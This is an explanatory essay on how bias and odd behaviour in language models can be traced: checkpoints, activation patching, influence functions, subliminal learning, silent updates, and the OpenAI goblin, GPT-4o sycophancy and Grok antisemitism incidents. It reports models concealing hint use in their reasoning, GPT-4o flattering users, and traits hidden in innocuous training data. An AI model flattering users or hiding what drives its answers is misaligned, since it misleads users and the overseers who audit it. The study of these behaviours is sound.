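The full text of a model's reasoning is valuable to rivals because they can train their own models to imitate it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding this text. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour without training the model to make it presentable to customers. This second argument is serious, since a model trained to write acceptable reasons might become even less likely to mention an unacceptable one. But it supports hiding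 the text from the public more than from a court or an independent investigator.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint in an exam question. In 55% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. In another 12%, they appeared in neither. If hiring models behave similarly, a remark about an applicant's name could appear in the reasoning but not in anything the employer receives, and the applicant could lose useful evidence.

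The full text would help an applicant mainly if it contained such a remark, because the absence of one proves little. She would learn more if her application were rerun under another name. To do that properly, she would need the same version of the model and the employer's instructions and job description. If she tried it on a public chatbot with a short prompt, she might find no difference between the names, as Karvonen and Marks did before they added the text from Meta's careers page.

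## Following stereotypes back through training

Researchers need a language model's training data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out when it picked up a bias and from what text. The companies behind the leading chatbots publish neither, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its OLMo models, as does EleutherAI for its Pythia models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more than 780 checkpoints of these and related models to follow stereotypes from the first step of training to the finished assistant.

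Nearly all of a model's training is pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. OLMo 2 then goes through a much shorter mid-training on a smaller collection. Post-training comes last and turns the model into an assistant.

### Choosing between two sentences

The study relies mainly on two datasets of paired sentences that differ only in a stereotype. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. StereoSet adds 2,106 examples. In some examples the group stays the same and the description changes, so that Italy is full of lazy people in one version and diligent people in the other.

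In these tests, the model gives every token in a sentence a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. The researchers correct for length and calculate how often the stereotyped sentence is the more probable one. This percentage is the bias score, and 50% is supposed to mean that the model has no overall preference.

The 50% midpoint is unreliable for single topics. Before training, OLMo 2 1B (a model with about a billion weights) scored 21% on religion and 57% on gender. Its weights were still random, so these scores presumably come from the length and wording of the sentences. By the end of pre-training, the religion score had roughly doubled to 43%, but someone who compared it only with 50% might conclude that the model leans against religious stereotypes.

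### When the bias appears

| OLMo 2 1B | Bias score on CrowS-Pairs | Score on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| After 10,000 steps (0.5% of pre-training) | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| After 130,000 steps (6.8%) | 58.1% | 58.6% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 65.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% | 64.0% |

The bias score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 of about 1.9 million training steps and changed little afterwards. Almost two thirds of the total rise came in the first 10,000 steps. By then the model already preferred many stereotyped sentences, but it still did no better than chance (50%) on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

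Yahia and colleagues suggest that this happens because stereotypes are partly patterns of words that often occur together, which is also what a model learns first. To test this, they measured how strongly the training text associates two words *u* and *v*, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [*P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) × *P*(*v*))].

Here *P*(*u*) is the share of words in the text that are *u*, and *P*(*u*, *v*) is how often *u* occurs within 40 words of *v*. Suppose a million words of text contain "Italy" 1,000 times, and "lazy" and "diligent" 500 times each. If "lazy" occurs near "Italy" four times and "diligent" once, the PMI is log₂ 8 = 3 for "lazy" and log₂ 2 = 1 for "diligent". The difference of 2 means that "Italy" is more closely associated with "lazy" than with "diligent" in this text.

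Before training, the preferences of OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B had no relation to how much the training text favoured a stereotype. From step 2,000 onwards, both models tended to prefer the stereotype more often where the text favoured it more, after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that imbalances in how pre-training data represent groups greatly influence a model's behaviour, and that the model's behaviour can amplify those imbalances.

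Counting words cannot distinguish a text that repeats a stereotype from one that attacks it. An article that calls the lazy Italian a myth still adds to the count of "lazy" appearing near "Italian". The correlation between these counts and the model's preferences also doesn't prove that the text caused any particular preference.

### Same text, different bias

Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, each with 410 million weights, that had the same design and training text but different random seeds. A seed is a number that sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the text. If the text alone determined a model's bias, all ten would have the same bias.

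The ten overall scores on CrowS-Pairs ranged from 48.84% to 52.77%, a spread of 3.94 points, while the scores on the pairs about physical appearance ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%, a spread of 19.44 points.

Much of this contrast comes from the number of pairs. Only 72 concern physical appearance, so 19.44 points amount to 14 pairs. If ten models had chosen at random on every pair, their highest and lowest scores would typically be about 18 points apart on 72 pairs and 4 points apart on all 1,677. The figures therefore do not show that bias about appearance depends on luck more than other biases do, only that models trained on the same text can have opposite preferences on many individual pairs, depending on the seed. Someone who finds a stereotype in one model cannot assume that training on the same data again would reproduce it.

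A developer could not solve this by picking a fair seed either, because the model closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

The researchers also compared 25 models that differed in their training text. Leaving out Reddit, an online forum many people would suspect of spreading stereotypes, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests. But the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, and the overall scores hardly changed (from 56.2% to 56.3% on CrowS-Pairs and from 61.0% to 60.4% on StereoSet). Mixing two collections of text could also produce a higher score than either collection alone. Models trained on just one collection scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet, while a model trained on a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second scored 63.5%.

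These comparisons are weaker than the one between seeds, because the researchers used only one model for each collection of text. Scores on CrowS-Pairs spanned 7.75 points across all 25 models, and changing only the seed had produced a range of 3.94 points in the smaller Pythia models. A change of a point or two may therefore be due to chance, as may the opposite movements in the race scores. Separating the effect of Reddit text from chance would require several training runs with it and several without it.

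### Restoring one part of the model

To find where a model carries a stereotype internally, the researchers used activation patching. Karvonen and Marks had taken information out of the activations, whereas patching damages the input and then puts back one piece at a time. With the sentences about Italy, it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences normally, and the researchers record its activations for every token at every layer.
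2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy" as it enters the model. The model can then no longer properly read which country the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the recorded activations for one token at one layer. They repeat this for every token and layer.

If the preference for the stereotype returns in a restored run, the restored activations carry information on which it depends. The researchers measure the preference *D* as the average difference between the log-probabilities of the stereotyped and the opposite sentence, corrected for length. They then calculate the normalised indirect effect (NIE):

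NIE = (*D*(restored) − *D*(corrupted)) / (*D*(clean) − *D*(corrupted)).

Suppose the preference is 0.24 in the clean run, 0.14 in the corrupted run and 0.21 in the restored run. The noise removed 0.10 and the restored activations brought back 0.07, so the NIE is 0.7. An NIE of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means that the restored activations moved the preference further from its clean value.

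These numbers are close to the real ones for gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, when the researchers restored the word for the person or group after the first layer. A high value there is unsurprising because the noise enters at that word, so restoring it one layer later undoes much of the damage.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. In Llama 3.2 1B, restoring the feedforward parts of the first few layers brought back 59% of the lost gender preference, while restoring the attention parts brought back 1%. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring either part brought back at least three quarters. The location of a stereotype in one model is therefore a poor guide to its location in another.

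The method also explains only part of the preference. In OLMo 2 1B, the noise removed about 40% of the preference for gender stereotypes. The other 60% remained even though the noise obscured whom the sentence was about. This may partly be because one of the two descriptions is a more common word. Restoring activations cannot locate the remaining preference, because the noise never removed it.

### What post-training left unchanged

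Yahia and colleagues compared OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B before and after post-training. The same tokens and layers mattered in both versions of each model, and the NIE never differed by more than 0.17. They also transplanted clean activations between the two versions, which restored each version's preference about as well as its own activations did. When they restored activations at the word for the person or group after the first layer, the NIE changed by at most 0.024 depending on which version the activations came from.

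The strength of the preference changed somewhat more:

| Change in preference after post-training | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

The changes for race were all small enough to be due to chance. In every model, before and after, the preference for stereotypes was strongest for gender and weakest for race.

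Even with a public model, the researchers had to work out which checkpoint to use as the "before" version. The assistant's weights were nearly identical to those of the last mid-training checkpoint. They had almost no similarity to those of the obvious choice, the base model that the Allen Institute had published as its main release. Comparing the two main releases would have meant comparing models from different branches of training.

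The researchers conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. Their results show that post-training usually leaves these stereotypes in place, but do not rule out later methods. Karvonen and Marks, for example, nearly eliminated a racial gap in hiring decisions by changing the activations of finished models.

The results also do not rule out post-training as a cause of the hiring gaps. Post-training can leave an assistant's preferences between sentences unchanged and still teach it to favour Black candidates when a prompt asks whom to interview. The study's multiple-choice test is closer to how people use an assistant, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer. The two smaller OLMo models also strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training, which can make a biased model look neutral.

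The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters (weights), and the study's main conclusions rest on the two sets of sentences. The patching covered only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and only stereotypes about gender, race and profession.

### From one output to its training examples

Word associations link a stereotype to a whole collection of text. Someone who wants to correct or complain about one output may need to know which documents produced it. An influence function estimates, without any retraining, how the output would change if one document had been missing from the training data. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it, the influence of a training example *z* on an output *z*′ is

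*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text. Its gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The Hessian matrix *H* describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying a training example's gradient by the inverse of *H* estimates how the weights would shift if the model were trained without that example. Taking the dot product of this shift with the output's gradient estimates how much the loss on that output would change.

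A model with one weight shows how this works. Suppose a lender predicts the same score for everyone, the average of 100 old scores, which is 50. The loss is half the squared error. One old record has a score of 90, and we want to estimate its effect on the loss for a new applicant whose true score is 60. The gradients are 50 − 90 = −40 and 50 − 60 = −10, and *H* is 1, so the influence is 400. Dividing by the 100 records gives a predicted rise in loss of 4 if the old record is removed. When the lender deletes the record and recalculates the average, it falls to 49.6 and the loss rises from 50 to 54.1, close to the predicted increase.

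For a model with a billion weights, each training example has a gradient with a billion entries, and the matrix *H* has a billion times a billion entries. *H* is too large to invert, so practical methods compress the gradients and replace *H* with something simpler. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would lower the loss, but developers usually stop before that. Training runs can also differ by chance, so even the true effect of removing one document is hard to measure.

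### Checking the estimates

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reviews several ways researchers check such estimates. They can remove examples and retrain, retrain on many random subsets and test whether the scores predict the results, or see whether a method ranks known relevant examples first. These checks have given mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the actual effects of removing examples or changing their weight in training.

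Sindlinger and colleagues combined retraining with a search for known examples. They trained one small model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical pattern. They then chose test sentences that only the first model got right, and checked whether they could use influence scores to find the removed sentences.

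For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the pattern. The best result was 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time, and 35% for facts. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the top sentences usually mentioned Paris or France but not both.

The scores may still have been right. When the researchers also removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, their Wikipedia model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Models evidently learn some facts from scattered hints. The sources of a stereotype are probably at least as scattered, since many texts each make it slightly more likely.

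Two other methods avoid calculating a gradient over all the weights for every training example. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model slightly towards the output and another slightly away from it, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. This assumes that training on a passage affects the output about as much as training on the output affects the passage. To check the method, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages and retrained the model. The loss on the output rose more than when they removed passages chosen by three rival methods. This direct check covered only four outputs from a small model trained on literary texts.

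*Where Did It Go Wrong?* traces outputs to training examples by comparing activations. For each training example and each output, the method records the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and how that state would have to change for the model to begin the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how closely they match the output. In one experiment, the researchers planted 100 examples with factual errors, such as silver having the chemical symbol "Na", among 900 correct ones. When a model repeated the error about silver, about 99% of the ten highest-ranked examples were planted. In another test, on harmful examples, the method took 0.37 hours, while influence functions took 20.11.

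These results are impressive, but the researchers did not retrain without the examples the method found. They also knew that a small set of very similar examples had caused the error. They did not test the method on social stereotypes, which may have no such set behind them.

Retraining is the most convincing check, but it takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time for retraining. Retraining a leading commercial model even once to test a single complaint would take far more.

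### Searching for the same words

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo models, searching 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. It is this fast because the developers indexed every position in the text in advance, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It highlights long and unusual phrases in the model's answer and shows up to ten documents containing each one.

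When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a web page from the training data that contained the same words and judge whether to trust it. The developers checked whether the matching documents were relevant to the answer, but not whether removing them would change it. They warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

A model can also express what it learned in new words, so a stereotype can reappear in a sentence that nobody has written before. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first.

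### Traits hidden in numbers

Sometimes a training document contains no sign of the trait it passes on. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal, and searching the numbers for "cat" could not have revealed why.

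Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. The open models in these experiments learned through a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while their original weights stayed fixed. The trait passed on only when the adapter was a suitable size, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. With the best adapter, a student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without one. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

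The effect's fragility makes it less of a threat but harder to investigate, because an auditor who tests with the wrong system prompt may not see it. According to Nief and colleagues, other researchers traced the effect to the numbers in the data that the teacher and the student would have predicted differently. When they excluded these numbers from training, the student no longer acquired the trait. So the data did contain evidence, but an auditor would need both models to find it.

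Knowing the student's trait may not reveal the teacher's either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour can push the student towards a different one. These experiments concern harmless preferences, such as those for animals and colours, so they do not show that social stereotypes spread in the same way.

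### What an outsider could repeat on a closed model

| Step | What it requires | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring sentence pairs | The probability of a sentence the tester supplies | Only if the service reports it |
| Following bias through training | Checkpoints | No |
| Measuring word associations | The training text | Only on public text that may differ from it |
| Comparing seeds or removing data | Repeated training from the start | No |
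| Activation patching | The weights | No |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | No |
| Matching exact text | The training data | No, unless the developer offers a search |
| Subliminal learning | A way to train the model further | Yes, if the company sells this as a service |

The last row is an exception because the experimenters make the training data themselves. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's service for adapting its models. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there. The experiment also provides no information about the stereotypes GPT-4o already had.

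A model's finished weights are not enough to trace how a bias developed during training. Yahia and colleagues could patch Qwen and Llama, whose makers publish the finished weights, but to study a bias's history they had to use OLMo and Pythia, which also have public checkpoints from earlier in training.

Secrecy around a closed model prevents outsiders from starting most of these steps. The company's own engineers could take all of them except repeated full-size training, which would be too expensive, but they would still face the doubts about influence scores. Text matching is the easiest step to open to outsiders. Liu and colleagues say their tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company could let people search for a phrase without releasing all the data. They also warn that such searches can expose copyrighted text and personal information. This is a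 legitimate reason for a company to refuse, though it is also a convenient one.

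## Chatbots that changed after release

Researchers who patch activations or calculate influence scores work on a saved copy of a model, which doesn't change while they study it. The owner of a commercial chatbot, however, can change its weights, its instructions or both without changing the product's name. If someone complains in July about an answer from June, the system that produced it may no longer be running.

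### Why an old answer is hard to reproduce

When a company trains a model further on new data, all of the model's weights may change. Reproducing an earlier answer then requires the old weights. If the company has deleted them, repeating the training may not recover them, since a different random seed alone can change many of a model's preferences.

A company can also change the rewards it uses in post-training. At this stage the model writes answers, people or programs score them, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The finished model contains no record of the scores. Someone with the old weights might reproduce a biased answer without finding out that a reward had encouraged it.

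A company can change a chatbot's behavior much faster by rewriting its system prompt than by retraining it. The new prompt can apply to every user at once without changing the weights, so even someone with the right weights may get a different answer than the chatbot gave.

Some chatbots also read live content, such as web pages or social media posts, before they answer. That content may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

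Companies also train new models on text that earlier models wrote. An odd pattern in one version's output then becomes part of the next version's training data, so an investigator who searches that data will find the pattern's results mixed with its causes.

Even in an unchanged chatbot, the random choice of words can alter an answer. Programmers can switch this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. The answers may still vary, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch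 affects the order in which it adds numbers. The server's load can therefore affect which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

### One name, many versions

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes after release. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

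All nine developers offer programmers dated or numbered versions of their models. Seven of them also run a chatbot, but none of the seven discloses exactly which version the chatbot uses. A user who saves a screenshot of a biased answer therefore cannot record which version produced it, which is the first thing an investigator would need to know.

It can also be unclear which version of a model published test results describe. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main", while programmers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not specify which of these OpenAI tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they examined lets outsiders verify that the system in service is the one in the safety report. Six of the nine also have terms of use that forbid independent benchmarking or could discourage it.

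Outsiders can sometimes detect a change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 services that give programmers access to language models. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of each answer and compared each day's averages with the next day's. They reported a change only if the logarithms of the probabilities shifted by more than 1 on average (a factor of about 2.7) and the shift was far larger than that service's usual fluctuations.

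In a little over four months, researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. Companies that offer such models evidently do not always run them unchanged. The researchers found no suspected changes in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two, including Elon Musk's xAI, did not reply.

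Checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But the method works only on services that report probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the services the researchers could reach did so. The method also cannot distinguish a change in weights from a change in instructions or hardware, so a claimant could use it to show that the system had changed since her complaint, but not how it had changed.

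### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

A company with its own records can get much further in tracing the cause of a model's behavior, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. OpenAI's models had started often mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. This was harmless, but finding the cause took several months.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Since the release, the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

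With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more frequent again, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The system prompt partly explained this. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding tool Codex to compare answers the model had written during training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

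That did not explain the third of the mentions that came from outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company had applied the reward only to answers under the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had apparently spread from those answers to the others.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant",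 and users discovered the instruction, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports.

Each step depended on internal records:

| What OpenAI did | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Counted creature words before and after a release | Users' conversations, with dates and model versions |
| Found the concentration in one personality | The personality setting behind each response |
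| Compared answers to the same task | Answers the model wrote during training |
| Identified the reward | The score each reward gave to each answer |
| Followed the spread to other answers | Samples from successive stages of training, with and without the prompt |
| Found the habit in GPT-5.5's training data | The examples used for fine-tuning |

Users outside OpenAI could count goblins in their own conversations and read the instruction in Codex, but they could not know which rewards OpenAI had used.

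The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is good but incomplete. OpenAI does not report the most direct test, which would be to repeat the training without the reward and see whether the creatures stayed rare. It also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

A social bias would be harder to trace than the word "goblin" because an unfairly low rating for a job applicant contains no telltale word to search for. OpenAI would have to run the same applications under different names on every version of the model to find out when the bias began. Publishing the findings would also be riskier for the company.

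### A feedback loop in numbers

OpenAI describes the spread as a loop in which a reward favours some answers with a verbal tic, the model produces the tic more often, and the company then trains on the model's answers.

Suppose 2% of a model's playful answers mention a creature. The company keeps the answers that score well and trains the next version on them, and the reward makes an answer with a creature 1.5 times as likely to be kept. If *p* is the share of answers with a creature before selection, their share afterwards is

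1.5*p* / (1.5*p* + 1 − *p*).

If each version imitates its examples exactly, the share rises from 2% to 3.0%, 4.4%, 6.4%, 9.4% and 13.4% over five rounds. The first increase is one percentage point, which a company could easily overlook.

If the company removes the reward after the fifth round, the share stops growing but remains at 13.4%, because each new version still learns from the previous one's answers. To reduce it, the company must also filter the examples. If it discards half the answers with creatures in each round, the share falls to 7.2% and then to 3.7%.

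The loop can also carry the habit into ordinary answers. Suppose 0.1% of these mention a creature, and the company mixes one playful example with every nine ordinary ones. Creatures then appear in 0.1 × 13.4% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.4% of the mixture. A model that did not distinguish between the two kinds of example would mention creatures in ordinary answers about 14 times as often as before. Real models do distinguish between them, so the effect would normally be smaller.

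The same arithmetic applies if the reward happens to favour answers that call every nurse "she". After several rounds, earlier versions of the model would have written much of the training text that does this. An investigator searching for the source of one answer would then find those texts rather than the reward that started the loop.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI released a more worrying change that its tests had missed. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the tests didn't catch this.

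The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Two new rewards can together make training favor flattering answers over honest ones, even when neither would do so alone. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each new reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the company adds one new reward with 35% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher by 0.65 × 3 − 0.35 × 2 = 1.25 points. If it adds both at 35% each, the main reward's weight falls to 30%, and the flattering answer scores higher by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points.

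OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. The results of automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, as would be expected with a model that flattered them. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

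OpenAI had expected its update to GPT-4o to be subtle and had not announced it proactively. On the night of 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked GPT-4o the same question once a day that week could have received answers from the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

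OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. The new tests can detect flattery in later models but would not have detected the goblins, and a company could likewise miss a bias it has never tested for.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

OpenAI investigated itself in both cases, and outsiders had to take its word for most of what it found. They had somewhat more information about Grok, xAI's chatbot, because Grok replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network, and because xAI had promised, after an earlier incident, to publish Grok's system prompts. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* describes that incident and the promise.

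On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. PolitiFact reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions that weekend, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that on 8 July users were blaming the new instructions for a shift in Grok's politics. The same day Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI began removing the posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

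xAI later blamed a change in the software around the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said that it made Grok susceptible to the views in those posts, including extremist ones, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The company removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

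### What outsiders could check about Grok

Outsiders could test the effect of the instructions xAI had published for Grok. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper asked Grok the same political questions as the instructions changed. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, although Grok still leaned left on topics such as abortion. The instructions evidently affected Grok's answers without determining all of them.

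They could not test the old instructions in the same way. One of the sentences xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts and reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence does not appear there. This fits xAI's account of forgotten code, but it also means that nobody outside the company could confirm when Grok had received the sentence or what else had come with it. xAI copied its prompts to the public page by hand, so the page did not necessarily match the prompts Grok received.

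Musk first explained the posts by saying that Grok had been too compliant with users' requests. A few days later, he complained that attempts to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt had failed because of "garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports that the computer scientist Talia Ringer thought xAI had probably begun using its next model, Grok 4, before announcing it. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts, so anyone who tried to reproduce them then was questioning a different model.

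xAI could check its own explanation by giving the old model the same users' posts many times, with and without the old instructions. If the antisemitic replies largely disappeared without them, the instructions were a cause. That still would not clear the model. The same instructions might produce rude but not antisemitic replies from a model with different training, in which case both the instructions and the training contributed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* points out that xAI had published little about Grok's training data or methods, so outsiders could not investigate the second possibility.

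The deleted posts influenced Grok's new output within days, without any retraining. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes found a viral meme about it having called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its announcement that it had adjusted the prompts.

Matthias's adaptive lift changed its own settings, whereas xAI said that a company software update had changed Grok. By that account, xAI controlled the cause even if nobody there foresaw the posts.

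### What European regulators asked for

Kolodny reports in *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts* that the European Commission called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting the following week. On 19 September 2025, the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok, including questions about the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* reports that in January 2026 X answered a request prompted by posts involving Holocaust denial.

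By then users were also making Grok produce sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* quotes the Commission's spokesperson: "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them". Such an order can preserve only the records that still exist when it arrives. The antisemitic posts were already six months old, and an earlier retention order had concerned X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content.

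The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services and to send the Commission a separate report before they introduce a function that could critically change those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok. The investigation focuses on illegal content such as the sexualised images, so it may never establish what caused the posts of July 2025.

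According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok. When her article appeared on 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case, and the retention order had four weeks left.

### Records for a later trace

Anyone who wants to reproduce a chatbot's answer needs four records from the moment it appeared:

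- the exact version of the model
- all the instructions it received, including any that other software added automatically
- the context, meaning the user's message, the earlier conversation and every page or post the system read
- the random settings, such as the temperature and the seed for choosing words.

Even with all four, an investigator may not get the same words, because the load on the server will differ. Abraham and Bucknall add that a fixed seed is useless once the company has replaced the version it belonged to. But an investigator with the old version can run it many times and compare frequencies. If, for example, Grok's old setup gave antisemitic replies to a particular thread in 60 of 200 runs, and in 2 of 200 without the old instructions, that would show that the instructions mattered, even if no run reproduced the original post.

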